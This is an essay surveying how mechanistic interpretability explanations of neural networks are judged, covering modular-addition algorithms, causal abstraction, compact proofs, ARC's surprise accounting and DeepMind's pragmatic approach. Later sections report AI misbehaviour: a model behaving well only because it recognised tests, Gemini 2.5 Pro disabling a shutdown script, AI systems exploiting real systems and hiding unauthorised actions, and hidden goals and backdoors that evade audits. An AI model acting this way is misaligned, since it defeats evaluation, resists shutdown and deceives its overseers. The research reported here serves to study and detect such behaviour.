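Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 led to the right answer by the wrong steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard of explanatory faithfulness, also called mechanistic faithfulness, rules out such accounts. Under this standard, the values an explanation gives for each layer should closely match the network's activations at that layer. The four-row table for exclusive-or has perfect outputs but fails this test because it has no intermediate values.

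They also give four requirements for a mechanistic explanation. It has to concern the network itself, not surrounding software such as the program that picks a token from the network's probabilities. It has to refer to things that really exist in the network. It has to lead from cause to effect step by step, without gaps. And it has to be possible for a test result to count against it. An explanation can meet some of these requirements without meeting the others. Saying that a cube is heavy because it consists of tungsten atoms refers to real things but gives no steps. Saying that the aether pushed a bottle, which pushed a pen off the desk, gives steps but refers to an aether that doesn't exist.

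An explanation can only match a network's steps if there is a fact about what those steps are. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the ideal account of them the "ur-explanation". They argue for it by adapting the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument that a scientific theory that keeps making correct new predictions is probably close to the truth, since otherwise its success would be a miracle. They apply this first to the network, whose success on new inputs suggests that it has captured some real structure. They then apply it to the researcher's explanation, which is probably close to the ur-explanation if it predicts the activations at every layer and changing those activations has the expected effects.

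They add that the ur-explanation is unique, but their argument doesn't establish this. It gives a reason to think that a successful explanation is roughly true, but two different explanations might be equally successful. Their example of an explanation that meets the standard is an account of how small transformers do modular addition, and researchers have since disputed that account.

### Adding on a clock face

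Modular addition starts again from 0 when it reaches a fixed number, called the modulus. On a 12-hour clock, three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 when the modulus is 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to do modular addition with a modulus of 113.

In their account, which others later named the Clock algorithm, the network places each number on a circle, much like the dials that language models seem to use. On a 12-hour clock, each hour takes up 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. The cosine and sine are (0.50, −0.87) for 10 and (0, 1) for 3. The network adds the angles by multiplying these values together:

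cos(300° + 90°) = 0.50 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

sin(300° + 90°) = (−0.87) × 0 + 0.50 × 1 = 0.50

The point (0.87, 0.50) is at 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock.

To choose an answer, the network gives each candidate c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is the angle between consecutive numbers. The correct answer scores 1. If the network used one circle with 113 numbers spaced evenly in order, the answers on either side of the correct one would score 0.998, which is too close to 1. The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied therefore uses five circles, on which consecutive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 places apart. If the scores from all five counted equally and were added together, the correct answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2.

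Nanda and colleagues tested this account by ablation. Removing the five frequencies that correspond to these circles reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the other frequencies slightly improved it. When they replaced the network's final scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines, its loss fell.

### Adding with midpoints

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add two numbers modulo 59 and varied the attention layer. One version had constant attention, which gives the two numbers equal weight whatever they are. It still learned to add, even though such a layer can average the points that represent them but can't multiply their coordinates, which the Clock algorithm requires.

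Zhong and colleagues worked out that it uses the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. For a 12-hour clock, the midpoints of some pairs are:

| Pair | Sum | Midpoint | Direction from the centre | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 3 | 1 | (0.25, 0.07) | 15° | 0.26 |
| 11 and 2 | 1 | (0.68, 0.18) | 15° | 0.71 |
| 4 and 9 | 1 | (−0.25, −0.07) | 195° | 0.26 |
| 1 and 7 | 8 | (0, 0) | none | 0 |
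| 2 and 8 | 10 | (0, 0) | none | 0 |

Directions of 15 and 195 degrees point opposite ways along one line through the centre, and every pair that adds up to 1 has its midpoint on that line. Each of the other answers has its own line, so the network only has to find the line closest to the midpoint. Zhong and colleagues named this the Pizza algorithm because it is like finding the right slice of a pizza. It uses absolute values, which ReLU neurons can easily compute, instead of multiplication.

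The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is at the centre whatever their sum. The Pizza formula for the score of a candidate answer reflects this:

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which depends on the difference between the two numbers. The Clock formula doesn't have this factor, so Zhong and colleagues could tell the two algorithms apart by checking whether a network's confidence depended on that difference. In a network with constant attention, it did. When they limited this network to one circle at a time, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula for 75%. A single circle gave the right answer for 32.8% of pairs, but three circles gave it for 91.4%, because numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't on another. In a network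 with ordinary attention, confidence depended much less on the difference, and they concluded that this network used the Clock algorithm.

### One network with two explanations

Two networks that use different algorithms can each have one correct explanation, just as two sorting programs can. A single network with two conflicting explanations that both seem right is a harder case for Ayonrinde and Jaburi, and the network with ordinary attention now appears to be an example.

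Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had used as examples and examined the inputs to the neurons in their MLP layers. If a network has already added the angles, as in the Clock algorithm, these inputs all lie on a circle. If it has computed midpoints instead, they also fill the inside. They found a filled disc in both networks.

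They explain this by the form of the neurons. A typical neuron receives

cos(θa + φ) + cos(θb + φ′)

where θa and θb are the angles of the two numbers, and φ and φ′ are constants that the neuron has learned. If φ and φ′ are equal, the total depends only on the midpoint. In 703 networks of each design, the two constants were usually close to equal, with almost no difference between constant and ordinary attention. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

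Not everyone has adopted this conclusion. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) still describes Clock and Pizza as two algorithms for the same task. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) points out that the Clock and Pizza formulas each account for 81% of the variation in the other's scores, so a good fit to one is weak evidence that a network uses it rather than the other. The outputs of the networks in that paper barely depended on the difference between the two input numbers, so they don't look like Pizza's. This may not contradict Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, because a network could start from midpoints and later equalize their distances from the centre.

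*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) mentions a similar dispute, in which two teams explained the same model using inconsistent mechanisms, and both explanations appeared valid. In such disputes, better measurements may still show that one side is wrong. To find out whether several explanations can pass every standard test, researchers need a network small enough to search completely.

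### Testing an explanation by swapping activations

Causal abstraction is the most widely used formal standard for such tests. A researcher proposes an algorithm with named variables, and a mapping from each variable to the activations that represent it. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect as changing the corresponding activations in the network.

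In practice, researchers run the network on one input, replace the activations for one of the algorithm's variables with those from a second input, and check whether the output matches what the algorithm would give after the same swap. The share of swaps that match is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

The small exclusive-or network from earlier, with y = h1 − 2·h2, can be explained in two ways. One explanation is that h1 counts the ones, h2 detects whether both inputs are 1, and the network subtracts 2 if they are. Another is that h1 represents "at least one", whether its value is 1 or 2, h2 represents "both", and the network computes "at least one but not both".

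Whether an explanation passes a swap depends on how precisely its predicted output has to match the network's. Suppose we run the network on (0, 1), where h1 is 1, and replace h1 with its value for (1, 1), which is 2. The output changes from 1 to 2. The counting explanation predicts this change, but the logical explanation predicts no change, because "at least one" is true of both inputs. The logical explanation therefore fails if the outputs have to match exactly. But if we treat any output above 0.5 as a 1, the output hasn't changed, and both explanations pass this swap and every other.

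### Thousands of explanations of exclusive-or

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations of a network trained to compute exclusive-or, which had two hidden layers of three neurons each. They used the same two strategies that researchers use on larger networks.

The first strategy is to find a circuit and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues tested every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that gave all the right answers. They looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", by dividing its activations into a range that means 0 and a range that means 1. A reading had to be consistent from each layer to the next. The 85 circuits had 45,543 consistent readings in total, an average of about 536 each.

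The second strategy is to choose an algorithm and then look for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues listed 56 logical formulas for exclusive-or and tested two of them by swapping activations. They found 159 mappings with perfect accuracy, including some for each of the two formulas.

When the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. No network had only one circuit with only one interpretation. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers alone.

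These counts probably overstate the problem. Running a circuit on its own is the easier test that Bushnaq and colleagues criticised, and many of the 85 circuits might fail if an adversary could switch other parts of the network back on. Several circuits can also work because the network has redundant parts, in which case a complete explanation would describe all of them. Exclusive-or also has only four basic inputs, too few to rule out many explanations. Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates. A language model must compute far more than these networks but is also far larger, so the experiments don't show how many explanations it would have.

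The 159 mappings are harder to dismiss. They passed a test of what happens inside the network, and they support two different formulas.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

Méloux and colleagues allowed only simple mappings. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) allowed mappings of any complexity. Each mapping transforms a layer's activations reversibly, then assigns parts of the result to the algorithm's variables. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, every algorithm for a task then matches every network that performs the task, with perfect accuracy when activations are swapped.

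If every input produces a different pattern of activations, the pattern identifies the input. A complicated mapping can then contain a table that gives the value the algorithm's variable should have for each pattern. To carry out a swap, the mapping can set the activations to ones that make the rest of the network produce the required output. The network never has to compute the variable, because the mapping looks it up in the table. Bushnaq and colleagues used a similar lookup table as a counterexample, but here the table is in the mapping.

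The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that no layer loses information about the input, that for any output, each layer has some activations that would produce it, and that the network has enough neurons in the right order to hold the algorithm's variables. Sutter and colleagues argue that these conditions are roughly true of many real networks. The proof also assumes that the network can do the task, though their experiments suggest that even this isn't always necessary.

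One experiment used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. The researchers trained a small neural network to map between each language model and the algorithm, and tried it on models with 31 million to 410 million weights. The mapping reached perfect accuracy even on untrained models, whose weights were still random.

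### The wall that runs a word processor

Philosophers had already discussed this problem. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a simple machine that moves between a limited number of states. Suppose a program goes through the states A, B, A, B, and a rock goes through four slightly different physical states, r1 to r4. If we count r1 and r3 as A, and r2 and r4 as B, the rock has run the program. John Searle similarly claimed in the early 1990s that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules matched the program's structure. He concluded that whether something computes depends on an observer.

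David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a system runs a program only if it would also have gone through the right states had it started differently or received other inputs. The state of a real program also has many parts, such as the contents of separate memory locations, and each must correspond to its own part of the physical system. The mapping for the rock covers only what happened in those four seconds, and it doesn't match separate parts of the program's state to separate parts of the rock.

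Causal abstraction includes both of Chalmers's requirements. Swapping activations tests what the network would have done in other circumstances, and each variable needs its own activations. The theorem of Sutter and colleagues shows that meeting both requirements can still prove very little, because after an arbitrary transformation, a variable's "own activations" can mean a quantity that depends on every neuron in the layer. When the researchers matched variables directly to neurons, with no transformation, the matches were generally the worst, although this method is closer to what Chalmers had in mind.

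### Restricting the mapping

One remedy is to allow only linear transformations, which can rotate the activations but can't contain a table of fingerprints. This worked fairly well in the experiment with names. Under a linear mapping, the match with the algorithm improved as the model learned the task and came close to perfect only when training was complete.

However, some networks may represent a variable in a way that a linear mapping can't find. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, because more powerful mappings could find such variables but may also match algorithms the network doesn't use. They are inclined to trust the linear results but say they can't formally justify this. Linear mappings also sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, so even these mappings may have done some of the computation credited to the network.

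Restricting the mapping doesn't guarantee a single explanation for exclusive-or either. Méloux and colleagues matched gates to neurons without transforming the activations and still found many explanations.

### Preferring the simpler explanation

Scientists often have to choose between theories that fit the same data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take the qualities that philosophers of science recommend for making this choice, call them explanatory virtues, and adapt them to neural networks. Their list includes accuracy, precision, consistency, appeal to general laws, and the ability to explain several things together. They give the most weight to simplicity, being hard to vary, and fruitfulness, which means success on data that nobody had when making the explanation.

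An explanation is hard to vary if small changes make it worse. They measure this with the quantity

log(accuracy) − complexity

and call an explanation hard to vary if no similar explanation has a higher value. An explanation that relies on a huge lookup table does badly here, provided that the mapping counts towards its complexity. A researcher who counts only the algorithm would miss the problem, since the algorithm for the sentence about the mango is very short.

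This measure doesn't guarantee a single best explanation, because it compares each explanation with similar ones, and several very different explanations can each beat those similar to them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also describe three ways to measure simplicity, which can rank explanations differently: the number of things an explanation refers to, its length in bits, and the length of the shortest program that produces it. Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is reason enough to reject an entirely different explanation, and they report that simplicity could not single out one explanation in their experiments.

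Researchers also have no agreed way to weigh an explanation's virtues against each other. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that the field's standards are still evolving.

### Testing on new inputs

Testing on new inputs is a good way to expose a lookup table. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment with names, but trained the mapping on one set of names and tested it on another. The mapping did badly, although it had worked on new sentences when the names were the same in training and testing. The new inputs therefore have to differ in a way that matters to the explanation.

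Rival explanations can also help researchers choose which inputs to test. Clock and Pizza give the same answers for most pairs of numbers, but Pizza predicts that a network will do worse on pairs that are nearly opposite on the circle. Zhong and colleagues tested those pairs and found this weakness in one network but not in the other.

This remedy doesn't work when no new inputs are left, as with exclusive-or. The alternative is to test the network's internals more strictly, by requiring exact outputs after a swap or letting an adversary choose what to remove. The counting explanation of the hand-made network passes the exact test, but the logical one fails. Nobody has yet applied such tests to all 45,543 readings of Méloux and colleagues' network. They would presumably rule out some readings, but nobody has proved that they would leave only one.

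### Explanations at different levels

Some apparently rival explanations are true at different levels of description, like those Marr distinguished. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that this is true of Clock and Pizza, which they treat as versions of one abstract algorithm based on the Chinese remainder theorem. According to the theorem, a few remainders can identify a number. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

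The networks do something similar but less exact. Neurons for one circle narrow the answer down to numbers that lie close together on that circle, and the right answer is the one that fits all the circles. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in transformers and in networks with only MLP layers. They also showed that the number of circles a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the fixed number. They compare the abstract algorithm to a standard graph-search method, which programmers can implement with different data structures.

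Accepting several levels of explanation removes the conflict only when the explanations make different kinds of claim. The abstract algorithm can be true alongside either Clock or Pizza. But under Clock, the neurons in the MLP layer receive the sum of the angles, while under Pizza they receive the midpoint, and both can't be true of the same network. Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations at the same level, so accepting several levels doesn't address their results. They mention that physicists accept a similar situation in classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions.

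Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation for a person depends on what that person already understands and wants to do. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly can use a less precise explanation than someone who has to guarantee its behaviour. There could still be a unique ur-explanation if these different explanations are all summaries of it. It would have to contain every detail that the summaries might need. A complete record of the network's weights and activations would do that and is certainly unique, but researchers already have this record before they start looking for an explanation.

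## The view that an explanation is judged by what it proves, predicts or helps to do

Some researchers judge an explanation mainly by whether it lets them prove something about the network, predict its behaviour, or fix a fault in it. Rival explanations of one network are less of a problem on this view. The Clock and Pizza accounts of modular addition would be equally good if they supported the same conclusions. An explanation that no person could read might also be adequate.

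### Proofs that use an explanation

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned explanations of a network into proofs that it reaches a certain accuracy. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP layer, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of inputs.

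There are 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible inputs, so a computer can run a network on every one. Doing so proves the network's exact accuracy without any knowledge of how it works. But this becomes impractical for longer lists, since ten numbers would give more than 10¹⁸ inputs.

A shorter proof needs an explanation. Gross and colleagues found that the attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies the numbers it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. In the list 12, 40, 38, 5, 40 gets about 12 times as much attention as 38, and the other two get almost none, so the network outputs 40.

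The head's output is a weighted average of what it copies from the four positions. Gross and colleagues used this to prove that a network must be right on a list if it is right on certain simplified versions of that list. These versions keep the largest and last numbers and contain at most one other value from the list. For [12, 40, 38, 5], they include [12, 40, 12, 5] and [38, 40, 38, 5]. The proof therefore checks combinations of three numbers instead of four. It also assumes the least favourable order, and computes the tables it needs once instead of running the whole network each time.

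A still shorter proof uses the rest of the explanation. Numbers well below the largest get little attention, so the proof can treat all of them like the worst one. The table gives averages for the 151 networks:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check simplified lists | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
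| The same, without one refinement | 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% |

The proof with simplified lists takes about four million times fewer operations than running every input, and loses less than five percentage points. The next step makes the proof only 16 times shorter and loses another 25 points.

The refinement in the last row shows how knowledge of a mechanism can improve a guarantee without making the proof longer. To save time, a short proof often finds the worst value of each part of a sum separately. Suppose one part is 10y and the other is roughly −10y, where y is 0 or 1. The true sum is always near 0, but the separate worst cases are 0 and roughly −10, which add up to roughly −10. The network can't produce that total, because the first worst case requires y to be 0 and the second requires it to be 1. If we know that the second part depends mainly on y, we can move that dependence into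 the first part before looking for the worst case, which gives an answer near 0.

Everything the explanation leaves out takes its worst possible value in the proof. This resembles the adversary in parameter decomposition, except that a proof must cover every possibility, not just those a search finds. A wrong explanation can therefore make the guarantee weak but not false. A lookup table doesn't count as a good explanation, because the proof would be about as long as the table.

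Gross and colleagues also found some evidence that better explanations give better guarantees. One group of proofs approximates the table of attention scores as a rank-one matrix. This approximation is closer for some networks than for others, and proofs of the same length tended to guarantee higher accuracy where it was closer. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, the closeness of the approximation accounted for 41% of the variation in guaranteed accuracy.

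Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend compact proofs for evaluating any mechanistic explanation, however researchers arrived at it, because the method measures accuracy and simplicity together. They list two later papers that use it, by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025).

Scaling the method is difficult because small errors accumulate. These errors may mostly cancel in practice, like the noise from unused circuits in parameter decomposition, but anyone writing a proof has to assume that they all add up unless they can show otherwise. When Gross and colleagues separately simplified each matrix behind the attention scores in a one-layer network, the error they had to allow for became orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. They also say the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insights into the networks.

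### Best guesses instead of guarantees

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research organisation, funded this work but doesn't expect proofs to succeed for large networks. According to ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024), a proof has to deal with every way a network's parts might interact, including accidentally. These interactions often have no pattern, and the absence of a pattern is hard to prove.

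ARC compares this to the digits of π. Mathematicians regarded a proof that each digit occurs equally often as out of reach, but anyone who treats the digits as random will guess that a tenth of them are zeros. ARC wants to reason about networks the same way. A researcher giving a heuristic explanation assumes there is no structure except what someone has pointed out, and makes the best guess on that basis. If someone later finds more structure, the guess changes.

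Researchers who study circuits already do this informally. Suppose they find a neuron that detects curves in an image and activates a later curve detector. To prove that the later neuron will respond to a curve, they would have to show that no other neuron cancels the signal. In practice, they assume none does until someone finds one.

For the networks that find the largest number, ARC produced a heuristic explanation that roughly follows the proof with simplified lists. It uses estimates of the errors instead of worst-case values, and its accuracy estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the guarantees were.

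However, an estimate can be wrong, especially if the network contains structure that nobody has noticed, such as a backdoor that makes the model misbehave when its input contains a secret trigger. ARC expects that the explanation will have to develop alongside the network during training, partly to account for backdoors.

### Counting surprise

To compare heuristic explanations, ARC measures how surprising a network's behaviour still is once someone has the explanation. An event with probability p has a surprise of −log₂ p bits, the same as the cost of writing down a token with that probability. The explanation has a cost too, because each pattern it relies on could have turned out differently:

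total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

ARC's example is a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs. It looks random, but its output is TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. A version with two inputs shows why:

upper half = x1 AND (NOT x2)

lower half = (NOT x1) OR x2

output = upper half OR lower half

The lower half is TRUE exactly when the upper half is FALSE, so one of them is always TRUE. The larger circuit works the same way, with seven gates in each half.

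Without an explanation, each of the 256 outputs had a probability of 1/2 of being TRUE, which makes 256 bits of surprise. Now suppose someone notices that the last gate is an OR. That costs 1 bit, because it could have been an AND. An OR gate with random inputs gives TRUE three quarters of the time, so each output now carries only 0.415 bits of surprise. Further patterns reduce the total again:

| Explanation | Its own surprise | Surprise that remains | Total |
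|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOTs in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Describing the pattern of NOTs takes 15 bits, and the pattern saves barely more than that until it is combined with the pattern of ANDs and ORs. Together, the two patterns prove that the output is always TRUE. ARC built the circuit by choosing the upper half at random and making the other half its opposite, so there is no further pattern to find unless one arose by chance.

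An explanation is worth less when there is less behaviour to explain. By the same count, the full explanation of the two-input circuit takes 5 bits, while the circuit's four outputs have only 4 bits of surprise without it. The four-row table for exclusive-or raised the same difficulty.

Surprise accounting resembles the two-part description of a network as a program and a table of exceptions. Under this method, ARC accepts a lookup table as a good enough explanation of memorised facts if no other explanation has a lower total. However, the totals depend on what else the network could have been. For the circuit, ARC assumed that every gate was equally likely to be an AND or an OR, but it is less clear what to assume about a trained network.

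### Networks with fewer than 1,500 weights

By January 2026, ARC had released *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, as a challenge to anyone who hopes to understand networks fully. ARC regards an explanation of such a network as an estimate of its performance, derived from the weights instead of from test runs.

The benchmark is sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and counting how often it is right. ARC conjectures that, with suitable advice about the network, a method based on its weights can always estimate at least as accurately as sampling for the same amount of computation. With 10,000 random inputs, sampling is typically off by only about 0.2 percentage points for a network that is right 95% of the time. But it works badly for rare events. A failure that happens once in a billion inputs will probably not appear in a million tests,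 and estimating such probabilities is one of the uses ARC has in mind.

ARC has spent most time on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For a list of two, this is the smaller number, and a network with two neurons can find it. After reading x0 and x1, a version that ARC wrote by hand has these activations:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x0)

h2 = ReLU(x0 − x1)

If the numbers are 5 and 3, h1 is 0 and h2 is 2, so the network picks the second position. This version is always right.

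The trained version has 10 weights and is wrong on about 1 in 13,000 inputs. ARC showed that the difference between its two output scores follows a separate linear formula in each of six regions. In four of them, the formula always gives the right answer. In the other two, it has the form a0·x0 − a1·x1, where a0 and a1 are equal to within about one part in 2,048. So the network can be wrong only when x0 and x1 are almost equal, in a wedge that contains about 1/(2π × 2,048) of all inputs, or 1 in 13,000. ARC needed only a few operations to calculate this figure, whereas sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs. The total surprise is about 40 bits, and ARC considers the network fully understood.

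ARC roughly matched sampling on a network with 32 weights that reads lists of three numbers, and thinks it more or less fully understands that network. It failed on the next network it studied closely, which has 432 weights and reads lists of ten numbers. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so ARC instead tried to find out what individual neurons do.

ARC worked out what five of the 16 neurons do. One holds the largest number before the latest one, and another holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it, or 0 if it doesn't. After 4 and 9, they hold 4 and 5. After 4, 9 and 7, they hold 9 and 0. Other neurons help to calculate the largest number when one position is left out. If that position contains the largest number, the result is the second-largest. ARC used this idea to write a network with 22 neurons that is right 99% of the time.

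Many people would say that this explains how to do the task, but ARC says it doesn't adequately explain the trained network, because nobody can use it to derive the network's 95.3% accuracy. Most of the other 11 neurons have many connections and no known function, and the approximations in the account of the first five introduce errors. ARC would consider just matching sampling "a major research breakthrough" for most of the larger networks in the collection.

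Unlike readability, this standard requires an explanation to account for a network's mistakes, which a tidy description of the algorithm can leave out. But an enormous calculation that nobody can follow could meet the standard if its estimate is good. ARC acknowledges this, calling its approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic" but perhaps not "interpretability".

### Tools that solve a problem

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) explains why Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team gave up the goal of completely reverse engineering networks. The team now starts with a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, then chooses a "proxy task", a version of the problem that lets it measure progress with today's models. It tries the simplest methods first, including ones that don't look inside the model.

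The team's main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misbehaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Researchers took the difference between its activations on two contrasting prompts, one of which suggested a test, and subtracted it while the model ran. This partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, and the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. The researchers did this with only a very incomplete understanding of the model's internals. Sparse autoencoders, on which the field had spent years, did no better than this single pair of prompts.

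DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 working on sparse autoencoders. It measured how accurately they rebuilt a model's activations and how few units they used, and improved both figures without learning whether the technique was useful. Nobody knew how small the error had to be for the autoencoders to be useful. The team says it learned far more by trying to use them for tasks. For example, it predicted that a classifier built from their units would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The autoencoders were good at revealing things nobody had thought to look for, such as signals for whether a model knows anything about a particular person or place.

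A second example needed no interpretability tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, was solving mathematics problems on a simulated computer when it learned that it would soon be shut down. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after being told to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning and suspected it was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the team changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model allowed it every time.

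The team also gives reasons to doubt that complete reverse engineering will succeed soon. Current models use tools and write long chains of reasoning, which makes their computation much more complicated than a single prediction. When researchers remove one part of a model, other parts may compensate, so the result doesn't clearly show what the removed part did. The team doesn't want everyone to abandon the goal, but it thinks even ambitious methods should show results on practical tasks.

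Lindsey describes a similar change at Anthropic, which now concentrates on monitoring models and finding the causes of misbehaviour. In some serious cases, AI systems, including Claude, have used cyber exploits against real people and systems and tried to cover up unauthorised actions. Investigators often need to know what the model was "thinking" at the time.

One of Lindsey's reasons limits what we can conclude from the Gemini example. Reading a model's written reasoning works only if the model writes down the reasoning that matters. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down that reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Reading written reasoning, the simplest method in DeepMind's toolkit, may therefore be getting less reliable, which would make methods that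 examine activations more important.

The neurons that Shone and Dunlap studied are also useful by this standard. Besides detecting harmful text, they helped an auditor find behaviours that other researchers had hidden in fine-tuned models. This did not require settling whether neurons are the network's true parts.

Some researchers think a focus on usefulness will lead the field to miss more important discoveries. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* pointed out that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before inventing them. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. DeepMind's team allows for curiosity but sets a time limit, ideally two weeks, for a project to show some result on a practical task. A complete theory of a network seems very unlikely to meet that deadline.

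Despite the change of priorities, some researchers at these companies still hope to read networks as programs. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a study from Anthropic, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) call this an ambitious hope and examine one obstacle to it. When concepts share space in a network, weights can connect them even if the connection is useless or harmful. If researchers could identify these accidental connections, they might be able to remove them and read the rest. Cammarata, at Goodfire, is more hopeful about mechanistic interpretability than he used to be.

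### Showing that a behaviour is absent

A tool that works on known problems may not be able to show that a model has no others. The rise from 0% to 8% in Claude Sonnet 4.5 was informative, but if the rate had stayed at 0%, the researchers could not have told whether the model was behaving well or still recognising the tests.

Suppose that 10 out of 100 models have a hidden goal, and that an auditing tool finds the goal in 8 of those 10 and never raises a false alarm. Of the 92 models that pass the audit, 2 still have a hidden goal. The audit is worth doing, because it lowers the chance that a model that passes has a hidden goal from 10% to about 2%, but it doesn't prove that the model is safe.

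Even the figure of 8 out of 10 would be uncertain. Researchers can measure it by training models to have hidden goals and asking other researchers, who don't know the goals, to find them. DeepMind's team recommends such exercises as tests of understanding. But a goal that arises by itself may be harder to find than a planted one. The team gives the example of a lie detector that works only when a model writes that it is about to lie. The detector would do well on a benchmark full of such statements and fail on a model that deceives strategically.

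The pragmatists largely accept the objection. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda calls it a narrow aim to understand a model so fully that one can "say for sure there's no deception there". According to a course outline from MAIA, an AI safety group at MIT, he thinks interpretability will never reliably catch deceptive AI and should be one layer of defence among several. The ambitious methods can't yet do better. Parameter decomposition, for example, reproduces even a small language model imperfectly, and the part it misses could contain an unwanted behaviour.

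A proof could show that a behaviour is absent, because it assumes the worst case for everything it doesn't explain. But someone would first have to define the behaviour mathematically, which is easy for "outputs the largest number" and very hard for "deceives the user". The guarantee would also have to be extremely strong, since a proven accuracy of at least 95.3% still allows wrong answers on nearly 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs. ARC's approach might eventually give a good estimate of how likely a rare behaviour is, but it also needs a mathematical definition, and the estimate could change when someone finds new structure.

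### Checking explanations written by AI

If an explanation is judged by its results, an AI system could write it. It then matters whether the system got its results from the network or from prior knowledge of the likely answer. Ahmed tested this in November 2026, in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, after Takehi and colleagues reported that GPT-6 Astra could read raw weights.

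Ahmed trained image networks with about 125,000 weights and gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights as text. Claude had no tools and couldn't run the networks, and the prompt didn't name the images or their categories. Some of the networks had learned CIFAR-10, a well-known collection of small photographs with four categories of vehicles and six of animals. Claude identified the collection with about 90% confidence. As evidence, it cited a pattern in the last layer that separates outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9, which are the vehicles in CIFAR-10's usual order, from the other six.

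To find out where the names came from, Ahmed moved the vehicle categories to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7. The network was as accurate as before, and Claude correctly found from the weights that these four outputs now belonged together. But it named them from memory, using the usual order, so it mistook the automobile and truck outputs for deer and horse. It interpreted nine pairs of categories, all incorrectly.

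Claude also guessed familiar collections when the images came from more obscure ones. It mistook Japanese characters for the handwritten digits of MNIST, another famous collection, and photographs of fast food for images from CIFAR-10. One network recognised types of land in satellite images with 99.57% accuracy, but Claude said with 70% confidence that its images were animal photographs. Claude correctly noticed that a feature it called "dark green" favoured one output, but concluded that the output meant "frog" when it meant trees.

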